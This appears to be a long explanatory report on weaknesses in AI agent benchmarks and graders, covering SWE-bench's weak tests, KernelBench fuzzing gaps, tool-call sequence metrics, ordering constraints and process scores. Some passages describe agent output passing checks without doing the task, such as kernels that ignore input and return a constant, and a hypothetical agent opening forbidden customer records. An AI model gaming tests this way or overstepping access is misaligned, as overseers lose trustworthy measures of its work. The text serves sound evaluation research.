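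Several groups have tried to measure how often SWE-bench accepts wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

In one example, the task was to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, and 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed it. They would all fail with a password stored as a number.

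Zhu and colleagues describe a similar failure in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue concerned fitting a curve to points with missing x or y values. The test deleted both values from the same five rows. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two columns had different lengths. The lengths matched in the test, so the patch passed, but it fails whenever a point lacks only one of its values.

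Yu and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses in such tests. Some never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but don't check the result closely enough, as in the Django example. To find cases of the second kind, they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then write tests to reject any that still passed. These tests helped much more than tests that ran additional lines of code. An initial set of generated tests caught wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks, and tests for lines that those had missed raised the total only to 198. The tests built around wrong patches raised it to 251.

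Stronger tests can introduce the opposite error, rejecting valid patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that, on 53 tasks, some tests depended on details of the gold patch. They revised or removed these tests before calculating the main results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that this count of tasks doesn't show how many valid patches the faulty tests rejected. The finding still holds without these tasks, as the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total.

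Other estimates range widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passes 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified under the official tests, but only 58.2% after an audit that searches for any input on which its patch and the gold patch behave differently. Some of those differences may be harmless, since an issue often allows more than one behaviour. To the extent that the audit's search was thorough, the 58.2% score is best read as a lower limit on the model's true success rate.

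Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents scored much lower at the time than on SWE-bench Verified. The average score fell by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### KernelBench and narrow fuzz testing

Fuzz testing replaces hand-picked inputs with large numbers of automatically generated ones. The grader runs the agent's code and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. No one has to work out the correct answers in advance, but the method can find only errors that the generated inputs trigger.

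KernelBench grades GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. An agent gets an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster kernel that produces the same results. The grader runs both versions on arrays of random numbers and compares the outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader varied the numbers but never the arrays' shape or memory layout, which overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

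Array shape matters because kernels usually split an array into blocks and process them in parallel. If the length isn't a multiple of the block size, the last block is only partly full, and a badly written kernel may include whatever is in the unused space. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) gives examples of bugs that appear only at particular small sizes, such as a dimension of 3. A test that always uses a dimension of 256 can't detect them, however many random numbers it uses.

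For some operations, the correct output was the same whatever numbers the test supplied. One task computes the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1. Their mean is always 1/n, so a kernel could ignore its input and return that constant. Another computes relu(x − 2), which is zero for any x below 2. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns zero will pass.

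To estimate the size of the error, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each of the benchmark's simplest tasks. They asked a language model, o3-mini, to look for flaws in these kernels and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels that an earlier project had published. The 31-point figure therefore describes that project's kernels, and kernels from another agent could be more or less prone to the same bugs.

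A second weakness is the grader's tolerance for rounding error. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) shows that when an operation combines many numbers into one, a fixed tolerance can be so loose that an output of all zeros passes. For instance, the mean of a million random values centred on zero is typically about 0.001, so a grader that allows an error of 0.01 would accept zero. The same paper describes KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version with hidden inputs and a tighter tolerance. The reported speed of generated kernels fell from 1.43 times that of the reference to 0.88 times under this version.

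More extreme inputs can expose bugs, but they can also make a grader reject correct code. In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, the most aggressive strategy detected bugs in 99% of its checks on ten faulty kernels, but it also raised false alarms in 94% of its checks on sixteen correct ones. The inputs included infinities and undefined values, for which an undefined output can be correct, but the grader treated any undefined output as an error. A benchmark's author can catch this problem by running the reference kernel through the same checks. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), KernelBench and four related systems do not even vary the arrays' shape or data type when they score correctness.

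### Testing behaviour and stating the requirements

A test is less likely to be too narrow if it uses only the program's public interface, meaning the functions and commands that its users already rely on. ExpertCrowd-SWE (Vrdoljak et al.), a benchmark of 100 tasks written by practising engineers, takes this approach. Its graders might add a job to a queue and remove it, or save a document and read it back, without checking which internal functions the program used. The benchmark also assigns weights to separate requirements and tests many of its graders on patches with known verdicts.

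The refund test above follows this rule, since it calls process_refund and counts the refunds with a function that already exists. Even so, it contains a hidden requirement. The issue says only that the customer must not be paid twice. One agent might make the second call do nothing, while another makes it raise an error. Both fixes stop the double payment, but the error would crash the test and fail the second agent. The author can make the test accept either:

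```
def test_no_double_refund():
    process_refund(order_id=1042, amount_cents=8000)
    try:
        process_refund(order_id=1042, amount_cents=8000)
    except Exception:
        pass                  # raising an error is also acceptable
    assert count_refunds(order_id=1042) == 1
```

If the shop does need the second call to do nothing, the author should keep the original test and add that sentence to the issue.

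Testing through the public interface does more to prevent false fails than false passes. DeepSWE, another benchmark, has hand-written tests designed to accept any implementation that works. *Veritas* took DeepSWE's gold patches and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. Whoever writes the tests also has to cover each part of the requested behaviour, including unusual inputs such as a password that isn't text.

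The instructions need the same care as the tests. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, found tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests check for it at one particular file path. An agent can therefore fail after writing a correct script and saving it in a sensible place. Anthropic says the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. It adds that when a leading model fails all of many trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable agent.

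Mismatches like this were common in the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) audited version 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of those, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't say so. The repairs also dealt with outdated software and tight resource limits. Afterwards, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that agents have now solved every task at least once.

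A prompt can also state too much. SWE-Bench Pro tries to make its inherited tests fair by adding a list of requirements to each prompt, such as details of the gold patch that the tests depend on. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that these lists often include details that no test checks. The agent then has to follow one developer's design for no reason, and has less of the problem left to solve. In the Terminal-Bench example, the author needs to add only the file path and can let the agent decide how to write the script.

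## Checking the agent's steps against an expected sequence

Some rules govern the order of an agent's steps, and a check on the final state can't detect when an agent breaks them. Suppose the shop in the refund example requires its agent to verify a customer's identity before paying. An agent that pays first and verifies afterwards has broken the rule, but the database contains the same $80 refund either way, so the grader needs the transcript to check the order of the calls.

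Many evaluation tools therefore compare the agent's calls with a reference path, a sequence of tool calls that the evaluation's author recorded as one way to do the task. For the refund, the path could be find_order, verify_identity, check_policy, process_refund, and send_confirmation. But an agent can depart from this path and still do the job properly, or make every call in it and still do harm.

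### Ways to compare two sequences

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the guide to an evaluation service, defines three pass-or-fail comparisons:

- Exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing added or missing.
- In-order match requires every call in the reference path, in the same order, but allows extra calls.
- Any-order match requires every call in the reference path, in any order, and also allows extra calls.

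Two other measures give a score between 0 and 1:

```
precision = matching calls / calls the agent made
recall    = matching calls / calls in the reference path
```

Precision falls when the agent makes calls that aren't in the reference path, and recall falls when it omits calls that are. Neither depends on order. To give partial credit for order, researchers use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of calls that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other calls come between them. If the reference is A, B, C, D and the agent does B, A, C, D, the longest common subsequence has three calls (A, C, D or B, C, D). Dividing by the length of the reference gives a score of 3/4.

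The names vary between tools. LangChain, which makes software for building and testing agents, has an "unordered" mode that requires the same calls and rejects extra ones. Its "superset" mode is equivalent to Google Cloud's any-order match, and its "subset" mode fails an agent that makes any call outside the reference. ADK, Google's agent-building toolkit, offers the same three comparisons as Google Cloud and uses exact match by default, according to its *Evaluation Criteria* documentation. ADK compares the calls separately for each turn and averages the results, so an agent that looks up the order one message later than the reference does can fail two turns.

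The code also needs a rule for when two calls count as the same. By default, LangChain requires the same tool with the same arguments. This suits process_refund, where the amount matters, but it would reject almost every call to send_confirmation, because the agent writes the email itself. Developers can relax the rule for particular tools.

A grader can also miss a correct step by pairing the agent's calls with the wrong reference calls. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation library that can accept a call if it contains at least the arguments in the reference. Suppose the reference has two lookups, one by email address and one by email address and order number, and the agent makes them in the opposite order. Its first call matches both reference lookups. If the grader pairs that call with the email-only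 lookup, the second call has no match left, and the agent loses credit for a step it performed. AuditKIT avoids this by searching for the pairing that matches the most calls.

### Scoring one good run and two bad ones

Consider three runs of the refund task. In the good run, the agent verifies the customer before looking up the order. It also uses a sixth tool, get_shipping_status, to read the delivery record before it pays:

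```
good run:           verify_identity, find_order, check_policy,
                    get_shipping_status, process_refund, send_confirmation

late verification:  find_order, check_policy, process_refund,
                    verify_identity, send_confirmation

double payment:     find_order, verify_identity, check_policy,
                    process_refund, send_confirmation, process_refund
```

The table compares the names of the calls with the reference path.

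| Measure | Good run | Late verification | Double payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 5/6 | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| Recall | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Longest common subsequence | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The good run fails exact match and in-order match because it swaps the first two calls. The swap also shortens the common subsequence by one call, and the shipping check lowers the run's precision. The good run scores no higher than either bad run on any of these measures.

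A harmless lookup and a second payment lower precision equally, since each adds one unmatched call. But the second payment counts as unmatched only if each reference call can be paired with just one of the agent's calls. Google Cloud describes precision as the share of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference path. By that wording, the second payment counts as a match, and the run that pays twice scores 6/6.

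The swap is harmless because the first three steps don't depend on one another. They can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Exact match and in-order match each accept only one of these, although in-order match would allow the shipping check. Any-order match accepts all six but also accepts the run that verifies the customer after paying.

### One ordering constraint

An ordering constraint is a rule that one particular step must come before another, leaving all other steps free. The refund task needs the agent to verify the customer before it pays:

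```
function verified_before_refund(calls):
    verified = false
    for call in calls:
        if call.name == "verify_identity" and call.result == "match":
            verified = true
        if call.name == "process_refund" and not verified:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The function passes the good run and fails the one with late verification. It checks the result of verify_identity because an agent could call the tool, learn that the details don't match, and pay anyway. It misses the double payment and passes an agent that never pays, but the final-state check described earlier rejects both. Together, the two checks accept the good run and reject the bad ones without a reference path.

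The constraint is much looser than a fixed sequence. The five calls in the reference path have 120 possible orders. Exact match accepts 1, any-order match accepts all 120, and the constraint accepts the 60 in which verify_identity comes before process_refund. Some of those 60 may still be unacceptable, such as those in which the agent emails a confirmation before issuing the refund. Adding a second constraint that the refund must come before the confirmation reduces the number to 20.

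To find which steps must happen in a fixed sequence, a task's author can ask whether reversing each pair of steps would break a rule or hurt someone. Looking up the order before or after reading the policy does neither, so the author should allow both sequences. As with any other check, the agent's instructions must state each rule.

Evaluators sometimes omit such constraints even where they matter. Anthropic's sketch of a refund evaluation requires calls to verify_identity, process_refund (for at most $100) and send_confirmation, but specifies no order, so a run that verified identity after issuing the refund would still meet the requirement. ADK lets developers write a constraint in plain words and has a language model judge whether the run obeyed it. For example, a developer can require the agent to convert a place name to coordinates before requesting the weather. A few lines of code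 can check a simple rule about two named tools more cheaply, and they return the same result every time.

### Why fixed sequences fail good agents

In January 2026, Anthropic advised against checking that an agent made specific tool calls in the right order, which it called a common instinct. It had found such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the evaluation's designers didn't anticipate. To avoid punishing creativity, it recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took. Anthropic bases this advice on experience and gives no figure for how often such checks reject good work.

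The problem should get worse as agents improve. Suppose a successful agent uses each of the six valid orders equally often and makes no extra calls, so that exact match accepts one success in six. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs will pass the check in 5% of them, and about a quarter of its rejected runs will be successes. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs will pass in 15%, and 88% of its rejected runs will be successes, so a developer who reads those transcripts will mostly find nothing wrong.

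Better agents are also likely to depart from the expected sequence in more ways. They may read extra records before an irreversible step, skip a lookup because the customer already gave the information, or use a newly added tool that does two steps at once. They also recover from errors. If find_order times out and the agent calls it again, the run has one more call than the reference and fails exact match, even though retrying was the right response.

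### The same models under three measures

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgentBench*, tested agents on 53 mapping and spatial-analysis tasks, such as finding the hottest parts of a city. The reference paths have 6.7 calls on average. The benchmark scores each run with three measures that compare only the names of the tools:

- The any-order score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, and ignores repeated calls.
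- The in-order score is the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the reference.
- The "exact" score is the share of the reference path that the agent reproduces from the start before its first departure. Unlike exact match as Google Cloud defines it, this gives partial credit.

Each task ends in a map, so there is also a measure of the result. A language model that can read images, GPT-4o, compares the agent's map with a correct one and scores it from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for the simplest set-up, in which the model calls tools without explicit planning. (The paper's tables label two of the models Claude 3.5 and Gemini-1.5, but its text attributes the same scores to the newer versions named here.)

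| Model | Any-order | In-order | Exact | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 | 66.2 | 52.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 62.6 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 64.1 | 53.0 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 51.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.3 | 51.6 | 29.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 38.4 | 29.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

All the measures separate the strongest models from the weakest, but they give different results for models that are closer together. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have nearly the same any-order and in-order scores, but their exact scores are 16 points apart. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B have the same exact score, but their maps are 29 points apart, so an evaluator who used only the exact score would conclude that they were equally good.

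The disagreement is much larger when the same model works in different ways. These are the scores for GPT-4o in three set-ups:

| How GPT-4o works | Any-order | In-order | Exact | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls tools without a plan | 69.0 | 51.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| Writes a full plan, then runs it unchanged | 83.6 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 3.7 |
| Writes a plan, then adapts to errors at each step | 79.6 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 59.1 |

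The unchanging plan had the best score on all three step measures but produced almost no usable maps. The other six models also scored below 4 on their maps in this set-up. Yu, Yang and colleagues explain that the plans named suitable tools, but a wrong file path or coordinate system stopped the work, and the agent couldn't adjust. When GPT-4o could adapt, its maps were the best of the three set-ups, but its exact score was the worst.

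GPT-4o judged its own maps as well as the others, so small differences between map scores should be treated with some caution. A drop from 51 to 3.7 is too large to be explained by GPT-4o judging its own work.

Failed attempts distort a comparison of sequences. When the benchmark separately measures whether the agent chose the right settings for each tool, it therefore compares only the agent's last attempt at each step, so an agent that corrects a mistake doesn't lose credit on this measure.

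### A perfect score for an inexact match

GeoAgentBench's three measures come from Earth-Agent, an earlier benchmark on satellite and other remote-sensing data. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) audited Earth-Agent's results and found a flaw in the exact score. The formula divides the number of matching calls at the start of the run by the length of the reference, so an agent that has completed the reference path can make any number of further calls and keep a perfect score. In the refund example, the run with the double payment would score 5/5.

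The audit found that in 218 of 1,532 results (14.23%), the agent's sequence differed from the reference but still got a perfect score for matching exactly. This share is not a rate of false passes, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether the extra calls did any harm or whether the agents' final answers were correct. The figure comes from one group of 59 tasks. In a later check on 203 tasks, the share was 5.67%.

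They fix this by dividing by the length of the longer sequence, which gives the double payment a score of 5/6. On the 59 tasks, this change reversed the order of nine pairs of agent configurations and changed which of the 26 ranked first. The corrected score measures what its name implies, but it would also penalize an agent that finished the task and then sensibly checked its work.

### When a fixed sequence is useful

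ADK recommends comparing tool calls for regression tests, fixed workflows, and tasks in which a small change in order or settings can produce a wrong result. Suppose a support agent has followed the same five steps for months, and an update makes it skip check_policy. A regression test would reveal the change, which the developers would want to know about even if the agent still gave the correct refund in the test. The comparison doesn't need a second language model, so developers can run it after every change at little cost. A mismatch in a regression test is a reason to read the transcript, since the new version isn't necessarily worse.

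Some procedures, such as a laboratory protocol or a bank's approval process, may specify every step, so following the sequence is part of the task. Often, though, strict matching enforces more than the rule requires. LangChain suggests it for cases where an agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. Only the order of those two steps matters there, but strict matching would also reject an agent that looked up the policy first and then made one extra harmless call.

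The comparison can also help locate a fault. A final-state check shows only that the refund is missing, while comparing calls might show that the agent followed the path as far as check_policy and then stopped. This is most useful in long runs, where a developer could otherwise spend an hour looking for the first mistake.

The location of a difference isn't always well defined. If the agent calls check_policy twice and the reference includes it once, either call could be the extra one. Zhang and colleagues lined up 1,586 pairs of differing runs on software and database tasks, using the fewest possible edits. One run in each pair had a slightly altered set-up. In 55.9% of the pairs, whether the runs differed early or late depended on which of two equally good ways of lining them up was used. The ambiguity was greatest for agents that repeated the same type of action many times, so an agent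 with five distinct tools would have less of this problem than a coding agent that runs one command after another.

### Accepting more than one route

A task's author can list several reference paths and accept a run that matches any of them. For the refund, six paths would cover the six orders of the first three steps. If the agent may also check the shipping status at any point before paying, the list needs another 24 paths to cover the orders of those four steps. A second optional lookup adds more than a hundred. Listing paths works only when they are few and clearly different, as when an agent can refund an order in one payment or item by item.

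AuditKIT supports such lists. It compares the run with every route, picks the one with the best combination of precision and recall, and calculates all its other reference scores from that route. This ensures that precision and recall come from the same route, but it also denies full credit to an agent that combines the first half of one route with the second half of another, even when the result is valid.

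Arora and colleagues warn that the resulting score is "an optimistic measure", because the code picks the route after seeing what the agent did. Suppose the listed routes for the earlier order with two damaged items include one with a single refund for the whole order and another with a refund for each item. If the code compares only tool names, an agent that refunds just one item matches the single-refund route perfectly. Each added route gives a bad run another chance to match. Arora and colleagues therefore treat these scores as a description of how the agent worked and use a check on the final state to decide whether it succeeded.

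Ordering constraints avoid the long lists by specifying only that some steps must come before others, which makes the sequence a partial order. For the refund, the author could require find_order, verify_identity and check_policy before process_refund, and process_refund before send_confirmation. These rules cover all six orders and allow extra lookups at any point.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) generates partial orders automatically. A language model reads the task and the list of tools and writes several plans, each a set of milestones with rules about which must come first. Code discards any plan that contains a circular rule or names a nonexistent tool. The system keeps the milestones and rules that appear in a majority of the remaining plans, such as three out of five, and removes redundant rules.

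An action can complete a milestone only if the agent has already completed every milestone that must come before it. For example, if the agent calls process_refund before the required verify_identity step, the refund earns no credit, even if the agent verifies the customer afterwards.

The evidence that this improves grading is limited. Shi and colleagues report that their system separates models' scores at least 85% more than evaluating the whole transcript does. But greater separation doesn't show that the scores are more accurate. The test also involved only four models, and the system changes how language models judge each stage, too. Majority voting can also get the requirements wrong. If most of the plans include an unnecessary shipping check, the check becomes a requirement, and if most leave out verifying the customer, that step isn't required. A person who knows the shop's rules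 should review the result.

### Outcome checks that assume a route

A grader can depend on the steps an agent takes even when the grader's author meant to check the outcome. WebArena Verified, for example, uses a traffic log for grading. When an agent publishes a forum post through the browser, the browser submits a form, and the grader checks the log for that request and the server's reply.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya that this method can't grade correctly. Baya writes a program that calls the website's functions directly, mostly through its application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can use. Baya can create the requested post without the browser submitting the form. The grader then doesn't find the form's request and fails the run, even though the post exists.

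To compare Baya with ordinary browser agents, Chow and colleagues went back to checking the website's final state and the agent's answer. In some tasks, an agent had originally passed by ending on the right page. Baya doesn't need to open that page, so they instead required the agent to report something that appears only there. They also removed 42 of the 623 single-site tasks because the instructions were unclear or the task was impossible. Baya completed 77.8% of the remaining tasks, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only the browser.

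An agent's developers have an interest in how an evaluator grades it, but this change did not obviously favour Baya. The browser agents could pass under either the new checks or the original traffic check, while Baya could pass only under the new checks.

Whether the original grader was wrong depends on what the task was meant to measure. *WebPageBench* (2026) deliberately grades the events that a web page produces as the agent uses it, including intermediate steps. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can operate a web page, but if the aim is to get a post onto a forum, the grader should check for the post.

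## When the steps themselves should be graded

A check on the final state can pass a run that the shop would not want repeated. The database may contain exactly one new refund of $80, against the right order, after any of these runs:

- The customer had two recent orders, and the agent picked one without asking which had arrived damaged.
- The agent never called check_policy. It paid because the customer was upset, and the order happened to qualify.
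- The agent opened several other customers' records while looking for the order, which the shop forbids. Reading a record leaves the database unchanged.

More outcome tests can catch an agent that guesses or one that never reads the policy. An agent that guesses between two orders will pass three trials in a row only one time in eight. An agent that never reads the policy will also pay a customer whose order is too old, so it fails once the evaluation includes such a customer. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. But an agent that reads other people's records can leave the database correct in every trial, so the grader has to check the transcript to catch it.

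### Broken rules, unsound work and wasted effort

A grader can ask a transcript three different questions, and the answers call for different responses.

| Question | Example from the refund task | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break a rule? | It paid before verifying the customer's identity | Fail the run |
| Was the work sound? | It guessed which order the customer meant | Report it, and add tasks in which guessing leads to a wrong refund |
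| Was the work efficient? | It looked up the same order six times | Report the number of calls, the time and the cost |

Normally, only a broken rule justifies failing a run that reached the right outcome. The breach matters even if nothing went wrong this time, and the agent knew about the rule if its instructions stated it. An evaluator who calls the agent's work unsound is mostly predicting that it will fail in other cases, and can test this by running the agent on them. If an agent wastes effort while processing a refund, the shop spends more money, but the customer still gets the refund. If the instructions set a limit, such as ten turns, exceeding it breaks a rule, so the run can fail.

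### "Lucky" passes by coding agents

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often coding agents succeed through poor work. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all with the same harness. They had enough data to build a reference for the 47 tasks on which at least five runs passed the tests. Those tasks supplied 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

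Code first labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. Reading a file, for example, counts as verifying if the agent has already edited that file. For each task, the code then merges several passing runs, usually five, into a branching map of successful routes. Runs that begin the same way share a path, which splits where they diverge. The map never includes the run being scored.

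Each run gets a quality score out of 100, with every component below also measured from 0 to 100:

```
quality = 0.25 * coverage      # steps matched on the closest known route
        + 0.25 * coherence     # forward progress, less backtracking and blind retries
        + 0.18 * stages        # share of the reference's stages that the run reached
        + 0.12 * stage_order   # similarity in the order of the stages
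        + 0.10 * step_match    # similarity of the individual steps
        + 0.10 * passed        # 100 if the tests passed, otherwise 0
```

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "lucky" if it scores below 47, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "ideal" from 70. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky, 69.1% were solid and 20.2% were ideal. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

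The code also sorts the lucky passes into five groups:

| Group | Runs | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Short fix that the agent never tested | 19 | Soundness |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | Soundness and efficiency |
| Apparently incomplete fix | 41 | The tests may have accepted wrong code |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | Efficiency |
| Valid fix by an unusual route | 15 | None |

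None of these groups involves a broken rule, and "lucky" doesn't describe all of them well. In one run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix to Django and confirmed at step 43 that the tests passed, then spent another 57 steps rereading directories. The run was wasteful, using 2.6 million tokens, but the fix didn't depend on luck.

If the 41 apparently incomplete fixes really are incomplete, the tests gave false passes and need strengthening. But the code marks a fix as incomplete largely because the run overlaps little with earlier successes, and Sahoo and colleagues did not run stronger tests on the patches to check.

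### How far to trust the label

Sahoo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 47 to separate passing runs from failing ones, not to detect luck. In a separate pilot set of 278 runs, the score that best separated the two was 46.4, which they rounded up. They then used the cut-off to divide the passing runs into two groups, but a low score may be typical of failures without showing that a particular success was lucky. The pilot scores also came from a formula with different components and weights, so 47 may not mean the same thing on the quality score.

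To check the code's stage labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions and reached a consensus on 192. The code matched 93.8% of those consensus labels, which is good evidence that it can identify exploring and testing. But nobody systematically judged whether the 122 runs deserved to be called lucky.

The pilot formula separates passes from failures moderately well. Given a random passing run and a random failing run, it scores the passing run higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It classifies 72% of runs correctly, but predicting that every run passed would be correct for 63%. A simpler method, which scores a run by its closest match among earlier successes, ranks such pairs correctly about 81% of the time. How an agent works is therefore related to whether it succeeds, but too loosely for a process score to overrule the tests.

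The quality score also penalises new methods, because 65 of its 100 points depend on resemblance to earlier successes. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, which is sound practice, but the run scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and calculate that leaving out the 15 valid but unusual fixes lowers the lucky rate to 9.4%. However, those 15 are just the runs that fitted none of the other groups, so more good runs could have been labelled "lucky".

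Unusual runs don't always score badly. About 53% of the passing runs took an uncommon route in an orderly way, and their scores on the other components generally kept them out of the lucky group. The choice of reference still matters. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the maps from five randomly chosen successes by other models, the lucky rate was 8.3%.

A low score can be a good reason to read a transcript. On a task from Requests, a Python library for web traffic, GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script to reproduce the bug but never editing the library. Passing without an edit should be impossible, because SWE-bench selects tests that fail on the original code. Either the tests can pass without a fix or the log is missing an edit. The same task produced 16 of the 122 lucky passes, so a fault in the task could noticeably affect the overall rate of lucky passes.

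*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses process measures in this more limited way. It compares 2,500 coding runs and finds, for example, that one agent solved a task in 10 steps and another took 49. Patterns such as repeated searching mainly indicated which tasks were difficult. The paper proposes using these measures to choose which runs to inspect and to explain differences between agents, while keeping the test result as the measure of success.

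### Choosing the right item without opening the others

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in web agents. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites. Software behind each site records which items the agent opens and what information it sees. Many tasks include look-alikes, which match the right item in a list of results but differ in a detail that appears only on each item's own page.

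In one task, Priya Patel has sent several similar emails, and the agent must star the one that mentions "ProjectAlpha006". The reference solution opens two look-alikes before it opens and stars the right email. Two agents, Fara and UI-TARS, starred the right email without opening either look-alike. Chung and colleagues say the agents chose it "without sufficient information".

That criticism seems too harsh. UI-TARS searched for the keyword and starred the email it found, as many people would. Fara ran the same search and also opened the email. Only the keyword distinguished the right email, so opening the others would have added little. A grader that required agents to inspect every alternative would penalise a sensible shortcut.

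Similar haste caused a real error in a shopping task. UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first result, which was a look-alike, put it in the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, and claimed that the warranty was two years. An outcome grader catches this mistake without examining the steps, because the wrong dress is in the cart.

Adding look-alikes can therefore test for carelessness while still grading the outcome. The last item UI-TARS opened before acting was the right one in 53.8% of tasks with one look-alike and 37.3% of tasks with three. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 98.7% and 89.8%. The harder tasks may differ in other ways, so the look-alikes may not explain the whole decline.

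Agents rarely succeeded without having opened the right item immediately beforehand. The published success rates imply that such successes added less than one percentage point to any agent's score. This figure excludes runs like Fara's, in which the agent opened the right item but ignored the others.

### Scoring every turn with a language model

Some process failures are hard to detect with code. An agent can misunderstand a customer's request without any tool returning an error, and it can recover from an error that a tool does return. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that look for errors and warnings in each step's output. The rules flagged 25 of 44 failed runs on general tasks but only 9 of 29 on retail tasks. When a language model, GPT-5-mini, also read the transcripts, the numbers rose to 43 and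 26. Every run in the test had failed, so the results don't show how often either method would wrongly flag a good run.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, go further and make a process score part of the pass mark. Their benchmark has 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and retail. One grader scores the outcome, and a second, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scores each turn of the transcript. The process grader follows written criteria for each task and gives four scores between 0 and 1:

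```
turn score    = goal * (0.4 * efficiency + 0.4 * information + 0.2 * verification)
process score = average of the turn scores
pass          = outcome score >= 0.75 and process score >= 0.60
```

"Goal" measures whether the turn was relevant to the task, "information" measures whether the agent used what it had learned, and "verification" measures whether the agent checked its results.

Three experts independently scored 50 turns from 25 tasks to validate the process grader. Each turn was scored on four measures, which gave 200 pairs of grader scores and averaged expert scores. The correlation between them was r = 0.912 overall and lowest for verification, at 0.886.

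This is strong evidence that the grader applies the written criteria much as people do, but weaker evidence that the criteria identify bad work, because the experts used the same criteria as the grader and a language model had written most of them. The model used experts' criteria for 40 tasks as examples, and people reviewed the results. Each turn supplied four of the 200 pairs, so they are also less informative than 200 independent judgements.

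The validation also did not test the most important decision: whether a whole run should pass. The correlation can be high even when scores are consistently a little too low, and a small shift could change many verdicts. On the tasks without images, the 20 models' average process scores ranged from 0.449 to 0.670, so many runs probably fall close to the threshold of 0.60.

One run shows how easily the process threshold could reject good work. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university experiment and calculate the volume of a fish bag. It opened one irrelevant page, but then cross-checked its sources and gave the correct answer. The turn spent on the irrelevant page scored 0.066, and the average over all six turns was 0.662. One more turn with that score would have lowered the average to 0.577 and failed the run, even with the same correct answer.

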